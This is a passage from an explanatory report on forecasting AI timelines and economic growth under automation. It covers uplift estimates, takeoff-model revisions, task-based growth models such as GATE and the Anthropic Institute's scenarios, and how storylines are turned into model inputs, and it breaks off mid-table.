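According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Both forecasters shortened their assumed doubling time for task length from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the task length an automated coder needs from three years to one. If task length doubles steadily every four months, that reduction alone brings his date forward by about six months.

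A lot depends on a judgement of that sort, and nobody can check it. It isn't clear what a three-year task means for an AI, or how much feedback from a manager it allows. The time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at four months per doubling.

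In August 2026, the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to set the effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. One uses the leading company's revenue, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The modellers extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift. They set the current level of uplift and how fast it is rising, and the model calculates the date by simulating the automation of the remaining coding tasks.

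All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for software progress, so an error in those would shift all the dates together. The same few people also chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, although Lifland checked a simplified uplift model first. They concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

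That simplified model is short enough to work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of engineers' speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift of an automated coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log2[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

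| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 months | December 2027 |
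| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift needed is the hardest of the three inputs to observe, but it has little effect on the result because the formula takes its logarithm. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.04 delays the forecast date by almost a year, although few engineers could tell whether they were working 20 percent faster or 4 percent faster. Changing both present uplift and its doubling time widens the range of dates. An uplift of 4 that doubles every 3.5 months gives May 2027, and one of 1.2 that doubles every 7 months gives June 2030.

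A reader of the August update asked how a speedup could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. If AI did 95 percent of an engineer's work instantly but couldn't do the other 5 percent, the engineer would be 20 times as fast and the company would still need the engineer. This objection is valid for the simple rule, which assumes that AI becomes able to do the last tasks at about the time uplift reaches 20. The full model can represent a long tail of tasks that only people can do, because it has a separate setting for how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, but the value of that setting also has to be guessed.

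In August, the full model also began to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Users can now test policies that cut the compute available for AI development. The forecasts also became explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the published dates leave out delays such as a pause or a regulator holding up a training run. A scenario that includes such a delay needs it added to the inputs.

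### How much AI speeds up research now

The estimates of present uplift conflict partly because they measure different things. Researcher uplift is usually smaller than coding uplift, because it covers everything a researcher does, including thinking, planning and reading results. The speedup of AI research as a whole is smaller still, because research also depends on compute, which AI assistance doesn't increase.

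The lowest figures come from experiments. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. A later METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

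Anthropic's staff surveys give the highest figures. The rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the model that staff were using in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the level of 4 is too high. This argument is weakened by differences between the surveys. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

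Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's personal view that some colleagues dispute, tries to estimate researcher uplift without self-reports. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard production function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This estimate depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time to other tasks, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for output to rise eightfold. A smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers will then have spent more time coding.

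The eightfold increase in lines of code is a weak measure of researcher uplift. In METR's early trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable work. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, researcher uplift would be about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, such as a tool to draw a chart of their own project. Kwa's final estimate of researcher uplift is roughly 2.5.

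Kwa estimates the speedup of AI research as a whole by raising researcher uplift to the power 0.55, a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. An uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This would reconcile Kwa's figures with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

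By August, Anthropic was closer to that line. It wrote in its public report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

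The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, showed a speedup of 1.9 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it.

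It is less clear how much a forecaster should rely on this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the inference that AI caused the faster progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. AI also improves fastest on tasks with clear answers.

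### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment came out. They estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup of AI progress due to AI, which is roughly the result of attributing 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent. His median for the superhuman AI researcher had been around the end of 2028. Now all the forecasters expected that milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

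Extending the recent improvement in AI research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty in the parameters. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speedup that staff report gives mid-2028. These methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. To include it, the forecasters returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those simulations is February 2027. In the median remaining run, AI already has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May gives a later date, because it rules out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

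Updating a model by filtering its runs takes little work, and a team can use it to check which of its storylines still agree with events. It works badly when almost no runs match the new evidence. A run in the most extreme 4 percent usually has several unusual parameter values at once, and the filter keeps all of them, including any that have nothing to do with the evidence. Having so few matching runs may also mean that the model's equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the parameters and the structure of their model but reached no firm conclusion.

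The formulas above allow a rough check. By Greenblatt's rule, a 1.7-fold speedup of progress requires a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to what Kwa inferred from code output in July. If coding is half the job and AI helps with nothing else, this requires a coding uplift of about 7, far above the 2 that Kokotajlo assumed in August. With an uplift of 7, his simple rule would put the automated coder about eight and a half months after early November, in July 2027 instead of May 2028. This estimate rests on too many assumptions to support a precise month, but it moves the date in the same direction as the revised forecasts.

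The speedup depends heavily on the first link. Applying METR's 80 percent to 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models, gives a speedup of only 1.3. A team choosing model runs for a story set in December 2026 should therefore filter them once for a speedup of 1.7 and once for 1.3, and check whether the plot fits both sets of runs.

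## Models of economic growth under automation

A takeoff model can estimate when an automated coder will arrive, but a scenario for the years that follow also needs figures for output, wages and investment. Economists usually get these by modeling the economy as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The effect of automation depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below one, scarce tasks limit how much the other tasks can add to output.

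Suppose an economy consists of equally weighted tasks with one unit of labour on each, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI makes half of the tasks free. Output at most doubles if the workers on those tasks have nothing else to do, and at most quadruples if they all move to the other half. The formula is

Y = [average of T^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, T is the amount of work on a task and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so each task contributes 1/T to the average. For a free task T grows without limit and 1/T shrinks to zero. If workers stay where they are, the other half of the tasks have T = 1, so Y = 1/(½ × 1) = 2. If everyone moves, T = 2 and Y = 1/(½ × ½) = 4. For any share f of free tasks, the limit is (1 − f)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay and (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)) if they move. The results differ greatly between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 0.2:

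| Share of tasks that are free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.2, workers stay | σ = 0.2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 3.2 times | 316 times |

Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. They limit the gains from AI even when AI isn't free. If AI supplies ten times as much of half the tasks and no workers switch tasks, output rises 1.8-fold, already close to the limit of 2.

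The same example shows what can happen to wages. Because the AI is free, all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Each of them earns four times as much as before, whether or not displaced workers join them, and displaced workers who can't move to those tasks earn nothing. Real AI needs chips, buildings and electricity, so the owners of these take part of the income, and expanding their supply takes time. Growth models differ mainly in how they handle the owners' share and this delay.

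### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE*, whose loop from investment to automation and back appeared earlier, has three blocks. The first turns money into effective compute, which here covers the chips that run AI as well as those that train it. Its central equation is

dC/dt = g × C − δ × C + I × H × S

C is the stock of effective compute, and g is the growth rate of software efficiency. δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, set by default to 30 percent a year. I is the dollar value of new chips, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and S is software efficiency. Better software immediately improves every chip in the stock, while better hardware improves only new chips.

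Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive because factories and their suppliers can't keep up. With the default settings, adding chips at a yearly rate of half the existing stock costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding them at a rate equal to the whole stock costs 10 times the normal price. Hardware and software improve faster when the economy spends more on research, but doubling the spending raises their rates of improvement by only about 10 percent. Improvement in both slows as they approach assumed physical limits. Money is the only input to research in the model, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer.

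The second block converts effective compute into automation. Users set the training compute AI needs to do every task, and the gap between that and the smaller amount at which AI starts to take over tasks it doesn't already do. Between these two levels, each tenfold increase in compute automates an equal share of those tasks. For example, if full automation takes 10^35 operations and the gap is a factor of 100,000, AI starts to take over new tasks at 10^30 operations, and each further tenfold increase automates another fifth of them. Running a model for longer can replace some training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much compute to run a model has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it.

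"Digital workers" run on the computing power left over from training. The number of them on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one human worker, which is greater for harder tasks. So extra compute can raise output by automating new tasks or by adding digital workers to tasks that are already automated.

In the third block, people and digital workers combine through a formula like the one above, with a default elasticity of about 0.61. Their combined work L then joins with capital K, such as buildings and machines:

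Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

Doubling labor, L, raises output by 57 percent if capital stays the same, and the rest of the gain requires more capital. A stands for all other technology, which Epoch AI holds constant. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and use. The human workforce grows by 0.25 percent a year, but the economy can add digital workers as fast as investment allows. Once AI can do everything, the economy can invest its output to increase all the inputs to production.

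### GATE's results and their limits

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the world economy already grows by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The task percentages refer to what AI is able to do, which can be more than what it actually does.

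In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that companies spent about $200 billion on computing hardware in 2024. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually do all of their work, reaching that point sooner is worth many trillions of dollars, even though the first chips produce little.

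Potlogea and Ho think the model's default growth rate of 23 percent for 2027 is extremely unlikely to be right, so they tried three additions that make the model more cautious. One makes the planner undervalue research, since companies don't capture all of its benefits. Another has investors face a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two together cut initial AI investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

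Potlogea and Ho take the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely, because investors don't know when full automation will come or whether they will be allowed to keep the profits. In the default run, the planner knows the timing and doesn't need to worry about keeping the profits. A scenario that uses the default run's growth rates must also assume its level of investment, because the investment produces the growth.

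*GATE*'s results are least reliable near full automation. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the model, it assumes that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes the last stage of automation too easy. The model also has no new tasks for people to move into. But it holds other technology constant, which leaves out the new medicines, materials and machines that AI might invent. Models of this type therefore often show growth levelling off after full automation, and Epoch AI wants to test whether this still happens when research outside AI speeds up too. It left such research out partly because growth could then accelerate without limit, and the planner's problem would have no workable solution.

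A single measure of effective compute also becomes doubtful at large scales, because some training steps must run in sequence and moving data between chips takes time. These constraints could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and recommends the model for qualitative patterns rather than exact figures. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result disappears.

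The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI. He expected its approach to technology to become a benchmark, especially the distinction between software advances, which improve all chips, and hardware advances, which improve only new ones. He also praised its serious treatment of physical limits and human bottlenecks.

Golub's only real disagreement was with the idea of accumulating "digital workers". In his view, an economy accumulates algorithms and specialised machines, and people start and stop copies of an AI as they need them. He offered his other points as suggestions for follow-up work, and one of the most important was to replace the constant elasticity. An AI that does routine work can make an experienced professional more valuable, but a better one may later supervise or replace that professional. Golub thought that many of the qualitative predictions might not hold if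 the elasticity changes over time or differs between parts of the economy. He also wanted to see what taxes and subsidies would do. He noted that companies don't bear all the consequences of the dangers they create, so slower development might be good for society.

For a story, the model's most serious gap is that it has no wages, prices or interest rates, because a planner makes all the decisions. A writer can use it to work out how many data centres a rich economy would build, but not who loses a job or how pay changes.

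### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is mainly about wages and jobs. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues published it in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Their model covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group, which includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff and makes up 62 percent of the workforce.

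Five inputs describe AI in each scenario: the share of the economy's labour tasks that it affects, how much of that work people use it for, the productivity gain from each use, the share of uses in which AI works alone, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one. Two more inputs set how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, in which AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work.

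| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
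| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

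The substantial scenario shows how the inputs produce GDP. AI affects 30 percent of labour tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and it adds 0.45 to the logarithm of productivity, which is a gain of 57 percent. Since labour receives 60 percent of income, overall productivity rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 percent. Most of the other five points of GDP come from capital. Automation moves work to machines and raises the return on owning them, so investors build more, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger. Output per worker rises by about 9 percent, but labour's share of income falls, which leaves the average wage only 2.1 percent higher.

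In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third larger than it would be without AI, but labour's share is a quarter smaller, so workers as a whole earn about the same. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Workers outside the cognitive occupations do well because their work is the bottleneck, and demand for it rises as everything else becomes cheaper. Cognitive workers earn less, and almost 18 percent of them are unemployed. Transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them would restore their lost income, an amount Korinek and colleagues compare with the combined size of Social Security and Medicare.

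These wage results depend on how easily investors can add capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital, which makes the average wage in the extreme scenario 10 percent higher than without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at the old price, it is 30 percent higher. The average worker could therefore lose in a scenario with a chip shortage but gain in one with plentiful chips, even if the AI is equally capable in both. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation may also raise or lower wages over longer periods, depending partly on how much production needs scarce natural resources.

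How quickly employers can cut pay determines whether cognitive workers lose wages or jobs. If pay adjusts at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive wages fall 42 percent below the path without AI, but unemployment in the group stays under 3 percent. If pay adjusts very slowly, their wages are 3 percent above that path, but 24 percent of them are unemployed.

The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. To compare them with what people expect, they surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, its use and its effects on jobs, and ran the answers through the model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median implied rise in GDP by 2030 was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the answers implied rises between 3 and 19 percent.

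Even the extreme scenario is slow compared with takeoff forecasts. Its AI affects about 80 percent of cognitive work in 2030, and people use it for 60 percent of that work. In Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts, AI quite possibly surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. A scenario based on those forecasts needs inputs beyond those in the right-hand column, at least for AI capabilities.

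### Why faster research adds so little

Faster research adds little to growth from AI in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Research receives a set share of GDP, which is 3.5 percent in 2024 and rises slowly whether or not AI arrives, so AI expands research only as much as it expands the economy. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of ideas in the final year from 1.67 to 2.02 percent. The increase is small, and most of it comes too late to add much to the stock of ideas by 2030.

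Even if research stayed at its higher 2030 level, the stock of ideas would take decades to settle about 10 percent above its path without AI, because ideas get harder to find. Physical tasks also continue to hold research back.

For takeoff stories, a more important assumption is that new ideas make people more productive but don't make AI better or extend it to more tasks. Any gains from AI improving itself have to be put into the inputs by hand. The model therefore estimates how much general research adds to a given path of AI progress, not whether AI research could change that path. The paper calls its estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. A writer whose plot includes AI researchers speeding up their own field has to raise the inputs for AI's reach and productivity.

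### RAND's tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by RAND economist Sytsma (2025), varies AI's role, whereas the Anthropic Institute varies AI's reach. In Sytsma's "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In his "Agent World", it can also replace workers and researchers, and copies itself as needed. He simulated both from 2025 to 2045 with many random combinations of settings.

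Agent World grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and its economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A steady lead of 3.8 points would compound to only about 2.1 times over twenty years, so a minority of runs with very fast growth probably pulls up the average. In these runs, AI agents do almost all the research. Agent World's growth lead reaches 25 points or more by 2045 where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, and is much smaller where people do more of the research.

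Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result follows from the set-up, because slow human population growth limits Tool World by definition. The size of the gap depends most on how much compute an agent needs and how much the economy invests in compute. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and compute was scarce. Sytsma also assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs nothing. For a scenario in which governments ban autonomous AI, the comparison gives a rough idea of the income they would give up, and so of the pressure they would face to lift the ban.

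### Why the same story gives different growth rates

If a takeoff scenario has AI able to do 30 percent of the economy's work, *GATE* with default settings gives growth of more than 20 percent a year, while the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario gives 5.4 percent. *GATE* covers the world and the Institute's scenario covers the United States, but that difference can't explain a gap that large.

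#### Elasticity and the amount of AI work

The difference in elasticities, 0.61 versus 0.5, explains little of the gap between the models' results. By the formula at the start of this section, making 30 percent of tasks free and moving every worker to the rest raises the combined amount of work at most 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.61 and 2.0-fold with 0.5. The models differ far more in how much work AI does. Epoch AI's planner uses AI as soon as it is worthwhile and can run huge numbers of digital workers on each task. In the Anthropic Institute's model, people use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could affect, and it makes that work 57 percent more productive. How quickly companies put a capable AI to work is therefore the first number to settle in a scenario.

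The elasticity between tasks becomes decisive once AI is cheap and used everywhere. Jones and fellow economist Christopher Tonetti argued in 2026 for a value even lower than 0.5. According to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, they bound this elasticity using evidence on how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. The reasoning is probably that when machines get cheaper, companies use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The measured ease of replacement includes both responses, so the elasticity between tasks should be no higher.

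If that is right, Epoch AI's default is probably too high, because it comes from the middle of a range of estimates for the whole economy (0.45 to 0.87). But Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerates sharply with much stronger bottlenecks. Both sides could be partly right, judging by the table at the start. With an elasticity of 0.2, making half of all tasks free raises output at most 2.4-fold, but making 99 percent free raises it more than 300-fold. Weak links delay most of the growth until AI can do nearly everything, and how long that takes depends on the last few tasks.

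#### Reinvestment

In Epoch AI's model, extra output leads to better AI, which raises output further. The Anthropic Institute's model includes only the first step of this loop. AI attracts more capital, but that capital doesn't make AI more capable, and the model doesn't distinguish chips from other equipment. As a result, even an unlimited supply of capital at the old price raises the GDP gain in the extreme scenario only from 32 to 43 percent.

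Neither treatment fits every scenario. Companies have already planned much of the construction for the next two or three years, so a fixed path for AI is reasonable over that period. A ten-year scenario in which AI earns trillions of dollars but nobody buys more chips would need an explanation.

#### Physical work and robots

In Epoch AI's model, digital workers can do physical tasks using only compute, while in the Anthropic Institute's model, AI can't do physical tasks at all. The weak-link formula shows roughly how much this difference matters. Cognitive work makes up 62 percent of labour tasks. If AI made all of it free, then with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total work would rise at most 2.7-fold if workers stayed in their occupations, and at most about sevenfold if they all moved into physical jobs. Without robots, growth must slow as the economy approaches such a ceiling.

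Robots would remove the limit on growth from purely cognitive AI, but the economy has to build them out of steel, motors and batteries. Korinek and colleagues stop their analysis at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. To project growth in 2035, a model of purely cognitive AI also needs an estimate of how many robots will exist by then, and most takeoff scenarios are vague about this.

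#### Feedback through research

Models disagree most because they make different assumptions about what research can improve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect research sectors so that progress in one can help the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth heads towards infinity.

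Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's, in which research hardly matters. The two results are compatible because only one of the models includes the feedback from research to automation. The combination of loops also affects how to interpret takeoff models that cover only software. With Lifland's median parameters of December 2025, the software loop is slightly too weak to accelerate by itself, but extra money for chips and research could make it strong enough. Epoch AI's model can't settle this, because a sudden jump in software in that model would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year.

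The effect of automating research alone is less clear. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research as well would speed this up, but automating research without production might not be enough to raise growth sharply. Davidson and colleagues' result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but economists who stress weak links doubt that it will. Economists therefore still disagree enormously. Potlogea and Ho contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years with forecasts of more than 30 percent growth a year, and argue against being confident in either direction.

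Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a different objection to the models with explosive growth. These models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. But more researchers only help if they can divide the work into useful parts, do these at the same time and combine the results. A technological explosion is still likely according to the article, but a delay would be enough to change a scenario. A writer whose scenario has ten million AI researchers at work in 2028 should also run the model with gains that shrink at each doubling, to see how many years that adds.

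## Turning the words of a story into model inputs

To run one of these models on a story, someone has to turn the story's words into settings. Suppose a storyline has AI making "rapid progress" in 2028. In a takeoff model, that could mean faster growth in training compute, a higher coding uplift or a quicker rise in AI's research taste, and each would change the dates of later milestones differently. Even if the writer means compute, "rapid" could describe either threefold or tenfold growth per year.

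Joseph Alcamo, who set out the steps of the story-and-simulation approach, later named two problems with this step. The reproducibility problem is that writers leave many of their assumptions unstated, so another team can't retrace how the story became numbers. The conversion problem is that two teams can choose different numbers for the same word. Writing down every assumption makes a scenario reproducible, but it doesn't solve the conversion problem.

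Nouns can be ambiguous too, not just adjectives. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that a "region" in the climate storylines could be a world region, a nation or part of one. Similarly, "the leading company" in an AI storyline may or may not include the cloud provider that owns most of its chips.

### Low, medium and high

For the SSPs, modellers put a table of low, medium and high settings between the storylines and the numbers. Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *Future growth patterns of world regions*, give the main settings for one of three sets of GDP projections:

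| | SSP1: sustainability | SSP2: middle of the road | SSP3: regional rivalry | SSP4: inequality | SSP5: fossil-fuelled growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth in the leading economies | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Speed at which poorer regions catch up | High | Medium | Low | Low for the poorest regions, medium for the rest | High |

The team then chose a number for each setting and combined the results with separate projections of population and schooling. A storyline about education becomes an economic input through years of schooling, which raise a worker's effective labour. Each of the first four years adds about 13 percent, each of the next four about 10 percent, and each later year about 7 percent. A workforce with 16 years of schooling therefore counts as 4.4 times as many workers as the same workforce with no schooling. Average schooling hardly increases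 in SSP3 and SSP4, so it adds little to growth in either scenario.

World output in 2100 varies threefold across the five projections. Income per person varies more. From 2010 to 2100, it grows by 1.0 percent a year in SSP3, reaching 2.4 times its 2010 level, and by 2.8 percent a year in SSP5, reaching 12 times that level.

Two other teams made projections from the same storylines. Crespo Cuaresma's *Income Projections for Climate Change Research*, produced for IIASA, derives incomes in 144 countries from education and age structure. Dellink's *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, produced at the OECD, covers more than 175 countries and includes income from oil and gas. The two sets of projections could easily give different incomes for an oil exporter with weak schools.

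*GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024) reports that IIASA's updated projections are on average less optimistic than the OECD's. The paper gives no overall figure for the gap, but in its plot of growth by country in SSP2, the scale reaches about 4 for the OECD's figures and only about 2 for IIASA's, so the gap must be large for some countries. The updated projections are also lower than IIASA's earlier ones in all five SSPs, because Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann now expect less education, smaller productivity gains and slower catching up.

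Agreement among the three teams is weak evidence because they all assume that poor countries tend to catch up with rich ones. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that this assumption and the absence of major disruptions to growth in the projections are inconsistent with the history of developing countries. Leimbach and colleagues themselves include the lack of evidence for worldwide convergence among the facts they check their results against.

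Having several teams quantify one storyline is still worth copying, because the spread between their results shows how much the story leaves unspecified. A single team can't find this out. An AI scenario group could do this with little effort by giving the same two-page story to three modellers and comparing the settings they choose before anyone runs a model.

### The exchange-rate dispute

A story and a model can also agree on a number but measure it in different units, as happened with income in SRES. In 2002 and 2003 Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, objected that SRES compared countries' incomes at market exchange rates. A dollar buys more in a poor country, where rent and haircuts are cheap, so market rates overstate the gap between poor and rich. Economists usually correct for this with purchasing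 power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods cost the same in both countries. In the SRES storylines, poor regions close much of the gap by 2100. Castles and Henderson argued that because SRES started with too wide a gap, it overstated the growth needed to close it, and therefore emissions.

The SRES team replied that emissions come from physical quantities of fuel, and that a modeller who changes the measure of income must also change the measure of energy use per dollar. In an invented example, a rich country has an income of $30,000 per person and uses 5 units of energy per $1,000. A poor country uses 15 units of energy per person, and its income per person is $1,000 at market rates but $3,000 at purchasing power parity. The storyline has the poor country reach half of the rich country's present income, with the same energy use per dollar.

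| Measure of income | Growth in income | Energy per dollar | Growth in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
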